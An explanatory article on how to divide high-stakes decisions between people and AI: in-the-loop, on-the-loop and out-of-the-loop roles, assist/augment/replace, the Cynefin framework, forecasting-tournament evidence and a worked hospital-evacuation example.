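# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop AI: when to assist, augment or replace people in high-stakes decisions

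## The roles people and AI can have in a decision

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of sharing a decision between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Hospitals, armies, banks and public offices face this choice when they use AI in decisions that can do serious harm. They also have to settle whether the AI will supply information, recommend an answer or make the decision itself.

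Take a clinic that screens women for breast cancer. Someone has to look at each X-ray image and settle whether to call the woman back for further tests. If the clinic misses a tumour, it may go on growing until the next screening; a false alarm brings worry and perhaps a needless biopsy. The clinic could put the same AI program to work in four ways:

- The program marks suspicious regions on the image. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, studies the image and decides.
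- The program recommends calling the woman back or not. The radiologist weighs that against her own reading and decides.
- The program decides and puts a letter to the patient in a queue. The radiologist watches the queue and can pull a letter before it leaves.
- The program decides and the letter leaves. Nobody can step in on a single case.

The program might make the same errors in all four, but the number that reach a patient depends on what the radiologist does and on what happens when she does nothing.

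### In, on and out of the loop

The human is in the loop when the AI's output takes effect only after a person has approved it or made the decision. The human is on the loop when the AI acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop or correct it. The human is out of the loop when the AI decides and acts, and no person can intervene in the individual case. For example, if an AI program writes a clinic's letters and the radiologist goes home early, no letters go out if she is in the loop. They go out unchecked if she is on the loop, and they go out as usual if she is out of the loop.

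Engineers used the word "loop" for a control circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target, an actuator corrects the difference, and the sensor measures again. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined where a person fits into such a circuit when the machine is an undersea vehicle. A fixed program could do the undersea jobs that were the same every time, but not the many that varied. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and steps in, while a partly automatic machine handles the movements in between. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, reproduce a drawing from Sheridan's work that may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. It has a sensor and an actuator in a circuit that needs no person, and a longer circuit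 that runs through an operator.

Military aviation later took up the idea of a person *on* the loop. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) described a future in which, according to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), people would increasingly monitor drones' decisions instead of making them, but would keep the authority and ability to override them. Part of the attraction was that each pilot could handle more aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Brandon Baker, the service's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, thought one pilot should have charge of a whole fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft. The pilot would be on the loop for flying the drones, but a person would still decide on airstrikes and so remain in the loop for them.

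The campaign against autonomous weapons gave the three terms neat definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classed robotic weapons as human-in-the-loop if they need a human command to fire, human-on-the-loop if they fire under the oversight of someone who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop if they fire without any human input. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* examined the report's case under the law of armed conflict. Five months after its report, Human Rights Watch (2013) compared these terms with those of a US Defense Department directive and added a qualification that applies well beyond weapons. It counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop.

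### Assist, augment, replace

The loop terms settle when a person can intervene. A different set of words describes how much of the deciding the AI does. An AI assists when it gathers or analyses information and a person forms the decision. It augments when it recommends a decision and a person weighs the recommendation with their own judgement. It replaces the person when it makes the decision itself, with or without a supervisor. The two vocabularies cross like this for the screening clinic:

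| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | The AI marks regions; the radiologist decides | Does not arise: the AI makes no decision to supervise | Does not arise |
| Augment | The AI recommends; the radiologist weighs the advice and decides | Does not arise: advice waits for a person | Does not arise |
| Replace | Never on paper; in practice, when the radiologist signs whatever the AI recommends | The AI sends letters unless the radiologist stops them | The AI sends letters and nobody can stop one |

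Replacement with a human in the loop is the awkward combination. A clinic can drift into it through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, though no clinic would write it into its procedures.

Official schemes define these roles differently. The American Medical Association maintains CPT, the code set American doctors use to report their services. *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, divides medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. "Augmentative" software derives a new measure, such as a risk score. Software that recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment counts as autonomous, at one of three levels. At Level I, a doctor must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, the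 action starts automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Level I software therefore augments, in the sense defined above, with a human in the loop, while Levels II and III put the human on the loop. A hospital comparing an "autonomous" product with an "augmenting" one may find that both give the doctor the same role.

The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43, yet even the people who applied for codes and reviewed them still needed more clarity on the line between assistive and augmentative.

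### Four stages, each with its own level

A single label such as "human-in-the-loop" is often too coarse to describe a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can choose the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

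For the choosing stage, the model uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without involving her at all. The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. From level 6 up, the person is on the loop only if she learns of an action in time to stop or correct it.

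In the clinic, acquiring information means taking the image and fetching the woman's earlier ones. Analysing means finding suspicious regions and estimating how likely each is to be cancer. Choosing means deciding whether to call her back, and acting means sending the letter and booking the appointment. A program that only marks regions automates much of the analysis but none of the choice. A program that makes a recommendation automates nearly all of the analysis and puts the choice at level 4. The letter queue puts the choice at level 6 and automates the action. A clinic could also leave the choice entirely to the radiologist and automate everything around it, with software that fetches the old images and books the biopsy as soon as she decides. The term "human in the loop" would be correct for that clinic, but it would leave out most of what the software does.

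Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each level first by how it affects the people who work with it, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be, because automation changes human work as well as removing some of it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, apply this to AI that gives advice. A system that makes a recommendation has already done the analysis and chosen an answer, so the person starts from that answer and works backwards. They class such systems as highly automated and the person as a supervisor, even where the designers meant only to support the person. A system that lays out evidence for and against several diagnoses, without recommending one, leaves the choice to the person. Their argument is conceptual and they ran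 no experiment, but it gives a reason to think that augmenting people is closer to replacing them than the word "augmenting" suggests.

### The same words in other hands

Some researchers use "human-in-the-loop" for nearly the opposite of the meaning given above. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reserves the phrase for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice, as when a video service adjusts its recommendations based on feedback. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person runs the process and the AI supports them. In its example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for the injured knee of a patient with diabetes. The AI points out the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or replies that the acute pain matters more.

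By the definitions above, that physician is in the loop. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, follow the other usage. They describe software that finds personal details in British planning applications so that officers can black them out before publication. They call it AI-in-the-loop because it takes no action without an officer's explicit approval. They use "human-in-the-loop" for an AI that does the task alone and escalates the exceptions. A rule of that kind, under which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, is usually called referral.

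The distinction is worth keeping, despite its confusing labels, because it affects what one should measure. Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a reasonable measure of an AI-driven system. If a person drives, they would measure whether the whole process produces better results, such as healthier patients, with the AI than without it. They add that the two kinds are usually nested. For example, checking for drug interactions is defined well enough to automate, but the diagnosis around it is not. Their table of tasks puts the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease under automation and the choice of a treatment plan under collaboration. They assigned these tasks by judgement, without comparing error rates, so the table provides examples but can't be used as a guide to what is safe.

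A system's role can also change while its name stays the same. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes this change in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Many start by helping a person who makes every decision. As they gain the ability to act, they take over the routine decisions, and people step in only for cases that a rule marks as risky or uncertain.

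The phrase "human-in-the-loop" has another meaning in machine learning. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that it often refers to interactive training, in which people give a model input to improve it. In active learning, a common form of this, the model selects the examples with the least certain predictions for people to label. A radiologist who labels old scans for a developer is in the loop in this sense, but has no say in decisions about the patients whom the finished program later assesses.

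Policy documents often also use the term "human-in-command", which usually means authority over the system as a whole, such as deciding what it is for, where it runs and whether to switch it off. A hospital board can have this authority over a screening program that has no human in the loop. However, *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the term with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, a role that would ordinarily be called human-in-the-loop.

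### What the person can change

A radiologist who can only sign or refuse a program's result is in the loop, and so is one who questions the program at every step. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these roles precisely using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can compute. An oracle machine is a procedure that can pause, send a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue after receiving the answer. Here the procedure is the AI with its workflow, and the oracle is the person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The person may also halt the machine with no output, but that power alone does not make a question real.

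Write *x* for the case and *f* for the person's way of answering questions. Three classes follow:

- Trivial monitoring: no question is real. The machine computes the same result *g(x)* whoever is watching, and the person can only let it through or halt it.
- Endpoint action: the machine asks exactly one real question and stops. It turns the case into a question *r(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(r(x))*, is the result.
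- Involved interaction: the machine asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on the answers before it.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is a trivial monitor. A driver who picks from a list of routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient, most reliable) performs an endpoint action. A driver who types that she wants to visit her sibling, answers questions about times and luggage, and then gets advice to take the train has an involved interaction.

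The same class can include people in the loop and people on the loop. A radiologist who can only release the program's report or hold it back is a trivial monitor, whether the report waits for her signature (in the loop) or goes out unless she objects (on the loop). Requiring her signature protects patients when she is absent, but it gives her no more influence over what the report contains. If she reads the program's findings and enters the decision herself, she performs an endpoint action. If she can tell the program that a scar comes from earlier surgery, have it analyse the image again and then ask about another region, the interaction is involved.

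Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible, because each exchange gives the person another chance to catch an error and contribute what they know. But after a long exchange, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution produced a bad result, and so who should answer for it. The researchers infer the benefit of involved interaction from its structure and did not measure error rates. They also say that more involvement is not better in every setting.

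The mathematics also takes no account of fatigue. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are formally equivalent to one choice among 2<sup>20</sup> options, about a million, which no person could make. Asking a person a real question also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. At Notre-Dame in 2019, the fire alarm, which was not an AI system, relied on staff to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues class this arrangement as an endpoint action. The alarm message did not give the exact location, the employee on duty was on his third day on the job, and the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call.

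### The "humanwashing" objection

Wilson and colleagues would rather stop using the loop metaphor in most discussions of AI decisions. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. Some European rules encourage this because they apply only to decisions made without any human involvement.

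Part of their case is that the loop metaphor suits Sheridan's machines better than it suits decisions about loans or scans. In those machines, information travelled from the sensors to a controller, and instructions travelled back to the actuators. A decision about a loan or a scan draws on many sources and does not normally return to them. They also point out that being "in the loop" can mean either being kept informed, with no action expected, or giving instructions as part of a control loop. Because of this ambiguity, a supplier can promise control but provide only a dashboard that keeps people informed.

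The ambiguity seems the more serious of these complaints. Many technical terms are useful despite a poor metaphor if they have a fixed definition, and "takes effect only after a person has approved it" is specific enough to check. But as the objection shows, that definition leaves out what the person sees, how long she has, whether she can tell a wrong answer from a right one, and how often she disagrees. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether each use of "human in the loop" refers to training or to actual decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect.

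The British planning software shows why the last question matters. In a controlled test before the pilot, Malmqvist and Barber recorded that users accepted 92% of its suggestions and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. Those figures could come from careful officers using a good program or from officers who accept suggestions without checking them. Knowing how many of the wrong suggestions the officers caught would help distinguish the two.

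Anyone choosing among these roles does best to start with the decision and how predictable it is, then compare the errors of people, the AI and the two together, and divide up the cases on that basis. The next steps are to design how people will approve or supervise the AI's decisions, or justify doing neither, and to check what the law requires and who will answer for mistakes. The remaining work is to maintain people's skills, test the arrangement in use and change it when it fails.

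## Judging how predictable the decision is

Several guides on AI base the choice between replacing people and augmenting them on whether analysis can find the answer. If a radiologist is unsure whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, a biopsy can settle it, but a minister deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic can't find out beforehand how parents, teachers and the virus will respond. The guides assume that machines do best where analysis can find the answer and people do best where it can't. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about machines better than the claim about people.

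### The four settings of Cynefin

Cynefin (pronounced ku-NEV-in) is a framework for sorting situations by how cause relates to effect. Its name is a Welsh word that roughly means habitat. In 2003 Kurtz and Snowden, in *The new dynamics of strategy*, described how they had developed it through consulting work with companies and governments. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, adapted it for managers. It has four settings, each with its own way of responding:

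| Setting | Cause and effect | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Obvious to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond | A borrower pays too little, and a clerk looks up the rule for part payments |
| Complicated | Experts can find them by analysis | Sense, analyse, respond | A mechanic works out why an engine is knocking |
| Complex | They show only in hindsight | Probe, sense, respond | A police chief calms a town after a mass murder |
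| Chaotic | Nobody can make them out while they must act | Act, sense, respond | A mayor takes charge on 11 September 2001 |

The names of these settings have changed. Kurtz and Snowden called the clear setting "known" and the complicated one "knowable", while Snowden and Boone called the clear setting "simple".

The distinction between complicated and complex matters most for AI. Snowden and Boone illustrate it with a Ferrari, which is complicated, and the Brazilian rainforest, which is complex. A good mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together because it stays the same while he works on it. In the rainforest, a species dies out, the weather shifts or a farming project diverts a stream, and each change affects the rest. To steer such a system, people have to try something small, watch what happens, and then build on it or stop. Simon Fraser University's *Cynefin* uses raising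 a child as its example of a complex problem because parents do this all the time.

More planning doesn't help much in a complex setting. Kurtz and Snowden describe a group of West Point graduates assigned to run playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives and prepared backup plans, but the result was chaos. The experienced teachers gave the children some freedom at the start, then encouraged the kinds of play they wanted and broke up the kinds they didn't.

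One person can face all four settings after a single event. In January 1993 a gunman killed seven people in a restaurant in the Chicago suburb of Palatine. The deputy police chief, Walter Gasior, had to halt the first panic (chaotic), keep routine police work going (clear), call in experts (complicated) and calm the town over the following weeks (complex). To calm the town, he set up a forum where parents, pupils, teachers and business owners could share their worries and hear the facts. Snowden and Boone think he might have lost residents' trust if he had simply brought in experts to declare the town safe.

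In a fifth state, disorder, nobody knows which of the four settings applies. Biloslavo, Edgar and colleagues also call it "confusion" in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and strategic planning process within VUCA environments*. People can resolve it by breaking the situation into parts and placing each part in one of the four settings.

A setting can also change after someone has classified it. Snowden and Boone warn that clear settings most often collapse into chaos when success has made people complacent. This is a particular risk with automation, because organisations tend to automate clear work first and then stop paying attention to it.

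### A rule for AI, and three questions

Duke Corporate Education's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* applies the same distinction to AI. It recommends automating complicated decisions and using AI to augment people in complex ones. The publisher trains executives, and the author belongs to a foresight practice called Techistential. Roger Spitz makes the same distinction on the podcast Pondering AI. The article describes most failures of business AI as "category errors", in which a company hands AI the wrong kind of decision, and on this view better models won't fix them.

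To find out which kind of decision they have, leaders should ask three questions:

- Are the parameters known?
- Is there a right answer that someone can verify?
- Can anyone assess causes and effects before acting, or only afterwards?

A decision is complex if two or three of the answers are "no". For breast screening, all three are more or less "yes", because radiologists know what they are looking for, a biopsy can confirm it, and they understand a good deal about how tumours look. A company deciding whether to enter a foreign market would answer "no" to at least two.

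Most real decisions have both predictable and unpredictable parts, so Duke CE advises splitting them. Deciding whether to enter a market involves tax structures, supply-chain costs and estimates of demand, which AI can handle better than a team of people. The decision also depends on how regulation, international politics and consumer trust will develop. Duke CE recommends automating the calculations and keeping a person accountable for the rest.

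Splitting explains how the article can list financial markets among complex systems and also report that AI executes millions of trades a day. An individual trade is small, its price is soon known, and a firm can cap the loss. Whether to keep money in that market at all is a separate decision. People should therefore apply the three questions to a particular decision rather than to a whole field such as finance or medicine.

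Whoever decides which parts of a decision are calculable gains power over the outcome. Duke CE cites a 2026 study by RAND, a research organisation, that separates structuring a decision (defining the problem and the options) from choosing among the options. If an AI draws up the options, it can determine the result even if a person chooses. A company that lets its AI decide which parts are calculable has therefore delegated some of the structuring.

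### Adding the cost of a mistake

The three questions leave out how much harm a wrong answer would do. Sorting holiday photographs and reading mammograms might both get three yeses, but few people would automate them on the same terms. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with this by using two scales. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open to interpretation. Risk is how much damage a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. Together they give four types of decision, which the researchers illustrate with One NZ, a telecoms company in New Zealand that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026:

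| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate. An agent turns a marketer's request into a list of customers | Consequential: automate within set limits, with people handling exceptions. An agent upgrades a customer's plan |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let teams experiment. AI drafts ideas for a campaign and marketers pick | Strategic: people lead. AI recommends how to manage power use in the network |

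The consequential type is the most useful addition to Duke CE's rule. One NZ's managers decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price. They used that limit to decide which customer-service decisions the AI could make alone and which needed a human in the loop, then tried new agents on small groups of customers before extending them. The agents now resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. Breast screening would also be consequential, because the answer can usually be found but a mistake can be fatal. Under Duke CE's rule alone, the program would replace the radiologist. The matrix would add limits, a supervisor and a named person responsible for the risk.

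MIT CISR based the matrix on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Such interviews can show how managers divide decisions up and why, but not whether using the matrix leads to fewer mistakes. The One NZ examples also come partly from material that the company approved. In those examples, decisions move between types. One NZ's marketers began by using AI to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which the researchers regard as a shift from exploratory to strategic. The company has also been adding more automation that runs without a person to its network, which is the researchers' example of an area where people should lead decisions.

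### When expert intuition deserves trust

Duke CE and MIT CISR both leave people in charge of the most uncertain decisions, which helps only if people judge those decisions well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for good judgement. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict some outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

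Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighting and much of medicine were regular enough, but that long-range political forecasting and predicting single stocks were not, however experienced the forecaster. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel equally sure in both kinds of environment.

Prompt feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Acting on an AI system's predictions can also distort the feedback. A bank that refuses everyone its program marks as a bad risk never learns which of them would have repaid.

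Medicine contains both kinds of environment. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) put the diagnostic error rate at one to two per cent in visual specialities such as radiology and dermatology, and at around fifteen per cent in many others. They attribute the difference partly to the ratio of signal to noise. Many of AI's medical successes also come from the visual specialities.

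Because of that overlap, Duke CE's rule could reserve for people the decisions in which their intuition is least reliable. The regularity that lets a radiologist learn from thousands of images also lets a program learn from them. Where that regularity is missing, neither the program nor the person has much to learn from. How statistical predictions compare with expert ones on ordinary cases is a separate question. For complex events, the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments.

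### AI against expert forecasters

Elections, wars and interest rates are complex in Snowden and Boone's sense, but forecasts about them eventually turn out right or wrong, so researchers can test whether people forecast them more accurately than machines do.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between AI programs ("bots") and ten professional forecasters with strong records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. If the professionals gave a 60% probability to an event that then happened, a lead of 0.26 means that the bots gave it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second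 quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points, which would put the bots at 49% in the same example.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The choice of AI also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An organisation can't conclude from the summer result that its own system forecasts as well as an expert.

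The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a different test. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. It uses "dataset" questions, which come from series such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. One, from the company Cassi AI, was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

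Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison on those grounds and others. The company has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but several of its points are fair. The superforecasters in the test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. Many of the questions can be answered from sports results or climate records and don't resemble what governments and companies ask. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. Good Judgment's remaining argument, that Metaculus's professionals had always led the bots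 by a large margin, no longer holds after the 2026 results.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined whether the systems on ForecastBench add anything to the market prices they are given. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than copying the price would have. After a correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. When ForecastBench gave its own baseline models no price, they scored 51.5 on an index where answering "50%" every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.93. These results make AI forecasting look less impressive, but they are little evidence that people are better. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and after the same correction their median forecast did not demonstrably beat them either.

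De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, he wrote that they could not compete. He used to think that models would lack the feel for events that people get from living through them. He now believes that human forecasters often substitute judgement for research they have no time to do, and that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

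Tournament questions have precise wording and resolve within months, but leaders rarely face such questions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that research on AI in business strategy has mostly studied models as aids to people rather than as independent forecasters. De Neufville points out that a probability alone isn't enough to decide what to do. A decision-maker also needs to know why an event is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare. Even so, these results offer little support for giving people the last word on complex decisions on the grounds that they have better foresight. An expert who wants to overrule an AI's forecast should have a reason that others can examine, such as a fact the AI did not have.

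### Can only people invent?

Duke CE concedes that people do not predict better in complex settings, "and neither do machines". It then imagines an experienced team sensing a market turn that an AI has missed, which is hard to reconcile with that concession. Its main argument for people is that only they can redefine a problem, invent an unprecedented option and take responsibility for a choice whose result nobody can know. Its example is Muhammad Ali, who beat George Foreman in 1974 by leaning on the ropes and letting Foreman tire himself out. The article says that AI speeds up innovation but that people still do the inventing.

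Mathematics now offers a strong counterexample to the view that AI can only apply known methods. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which they found while working with the company's AI model Claude. A new proof of a problem that old can't have come from applying a known method. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the posted work extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and people working without AI announced a separate proof of the general version on the same day. AI is therefore not the only source of such ideas, and in this case it worked alongside a person.

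However, other people and software can check a proof line by line. If an AI produces a hundred bad ideas and one good one, checking removes the bad ones without anyone getting hurt. By the three questions above, mathematics would be complicated, because the terms are fixed, there is a right answer, and mathematicians can assess an argument before relying on it. Ali could not check his plan before the fight, and a hospital can't fully check a plan to empty its wards before using it.

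How freely AI should invent seems to depend more on whether people can easily test its ideas than on whether the ideas are new. Where people can test ideas, they have good reason to let AI invent freely. Where they can't, an AI's proposal may still be better than anyone else's, but nobody can tell in advance, and the same is true of a person's proposal. This supports Snowden and Boone's advice to run small, safe-to-fail experiments in complex settings. An AI can suggest many of these experiments, and a person can choose which to try on real patients or customers and answer for the choice. Better models do not weaken that part of Duke CE's case.

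### Would two people sort the same case alike?

A classification that decides how much power a machine gets should give the same answer whoever uses it. Kurtz and Snowden did not design Cynefin to do this. They call it a "sense-making framework" and value its effect on people's thinking more than empirical verification. In their experience, groups agree about extreme cases and disagree about those near the middle. They also noticed that the more important an issue is, the more people pull it towards the setting where they feel most capable.

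That disagreement is useful to a consultant running a workshop because it reveals people's assumptions. But it is a serious weakness if the label is meant to decide whether an AI may act alone, since important and borderline cases are where the label matters. A software team will tend to see a complicated problem, while senior managers may prefer to see a complex one that needs their involvement.

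Later work on AI has extended the idea without testing it. Biloslavo and colleagues apply Cynefin to strategic planning with AI in a conceptual paper. In *The Human Element of AI-Engineering Leadership*, Manning, Jaeger-Helton and Ellis (2026) propose a rival grid, based on whether the system is closed or open to outside change and whether the aim is to complete a set task or to imagine new options. They argue that algorithms will struggle to predict changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, but the forecasting results suggest that people struggle about as much.

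Careful people could disagree about sepsis in children, for example, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. By international agreement, a child has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the child scores two or more on a scale of organ failure. A program could apply that definition, so the case looks complicated. But Sokol and colleagues explain that "suspected infection" in practice means that a doctor has ordered a certain test, and doctors order it too often. Some infections never show up in the laboratory. The best treatment is uncertain, and two children can have identical readings while one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A doctor thinking about the score would probably answer "yes" to the three questions, while one thinking about treatment could answer "no" to all three.

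Much of that disagreement would go away if both doctors first said whether they meant calculating the score or starting antibiotics tonight, which are separate decisions. An organisation can also measure how far its staff agree. Two people who know the work could separately sort twenty past decisions, write down their answers to the three questions, and compare. Where they still differ after talking it over, it is safer to treat the decision as the less predictable kind, though this causes some delay. Manning and colleagues suggest asking which assumptions must hold for the AI's output to remain valid, and this is worth asking again once a system is running.

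### Chaotic settings: speed against novelty

Duke CE's rule doesn't cover chaos, where the arguments for machines and for people conflict. Software can act in milliseconds, and people may die while it waits for a human decision. But an AI that has learned from past cases may badly misread an event that resembles none of them. Kurtz and Snowden suspect that the chaos often came from applying best practice. Automatic action also spreads mistakes quickly. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world, though the update did not involve AI.

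People don't clearly have an advantage in novel situations, either. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody has reliable intuition about a kind of event they have never experienced. A person at the scene may have other advantages, such as smelling smoke that no sensor has detected or having the authority to abandon the plan.

Separating the action that steadies the situation from the decision about what to do next makes the conflict easier to manage. Snowden and Boone say that a leader in chaos must first act to restore some order and only then look for patterns. Some steadying actions, such as switching to backup power or closing a gas valve, have well-understood effects even when people don't understand the emergency. People can choose these actions in advance and let a machine trigger them. The actions should be limited in reach and easy to undo. Anything that commits the organisation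 for longer should wait for a person, if there is time for one to step in. If nobody can name a steadying action beforehand, the machine's speed is worth much less, because the machine would only be guessing sooner.

### A worked example: evacuating a hospital

Suppose that a river is rising towards a hospital with 200 patients. The hospital has an AI system that can read patient records, plan transport and send instructions. "Should AI run the evacuation?" is too broad to answer, but the managers can split it up:

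| Part of the decision | Setting | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| List each patient's equipment and medicines | Clear | Replaces: compiles the list and keeps it current | Nurses on the loop correct mistakes |
| Match patients to vehicles and to beds elsewhere | Complicated | Augments: recommends a plan | Doctors and a transport coordinator in the loop approve it |
| Decide whether to evacuate, and when | Complex | Assists: estimates flood levels and how long the move would take | The director decides after hearing from staff and other hospitals |
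| Respond if the power fails during the move | Chaotic | Replaces, for actions chosen in advance: starts backup power and calls staff | Staff on the loop keep patients alive and decide what comes next |

Matching patients to beds is complicated, so Duke CE's rule alone would let the AI do it. But the risk is high. Sending a patient on a ventilator to a hospital without a free ventilator could kill them, and nobody can undo the mistake once the ambulance is on its way, so a human approves each assignment. If approvals start to delay the ambulances, the managers could let the AI reassign patients who can walk and keep human approval for the rest.

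For the decision to evacuate, the answer to at least two of these questions is no. Nobody knows how high the water will rise or which roads will stay open. The outcome also won't prove the director right or wrong. If she moves everyone and the hospital stays dry, some frail patients may have died on the way unnecessarily, but she could not have known the hospital would stay dry. She can still run a small experiment by first moving thirty patients who travel well. This would show how long loading takes and how the receiving hospitals cope before she commits to moving patients in intensive care.

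The director can use Kahneman and Klein's conditions to decide whose instincts to trust. An intensive-care nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse has seen many such patients and soon found out what happened to them. The director has probably never evacuated a hospital, so her instinct about when to leave deserves less weight than the nurse's instinct about the patient, and probably less than a good flood forecast.

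Splitting the decision has a drawback, because in a complex system the parts affect one another. The time to leave depends on how long the transport plan takes, and the transport plan depends on which hospitals the director can persuade to help. One person should therefore be responsible for keeping the parts consistent. That person should also check how the AI frames the options. If the screen shows only departures at six and nine o'clock, the director may never consider staying and moving patients to the upper floors.

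If the power does fail, the AI starts the backup supply without asking, while nurses ventilate patients by hand. Once the supply is steady, the AI should go back to recommending moves and waiting for approval. Snowden and Boone observe that leaders who do well in a crisis often go on giving orders after it has passed, and a hospital could make the same mistake by letting its AI keep acting without approval.

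## Comparing people, the AI and the two together

A clinic deciding whether a screening AI should advise its radiologists or replace them needs three error rates: the radiologists' alone, the AI's alone, and the radiologists' with the AI. Many studies only compare people working with and without AI. These studies can show that radiologists do better with the AI, but not whether the AI alone would do better still.

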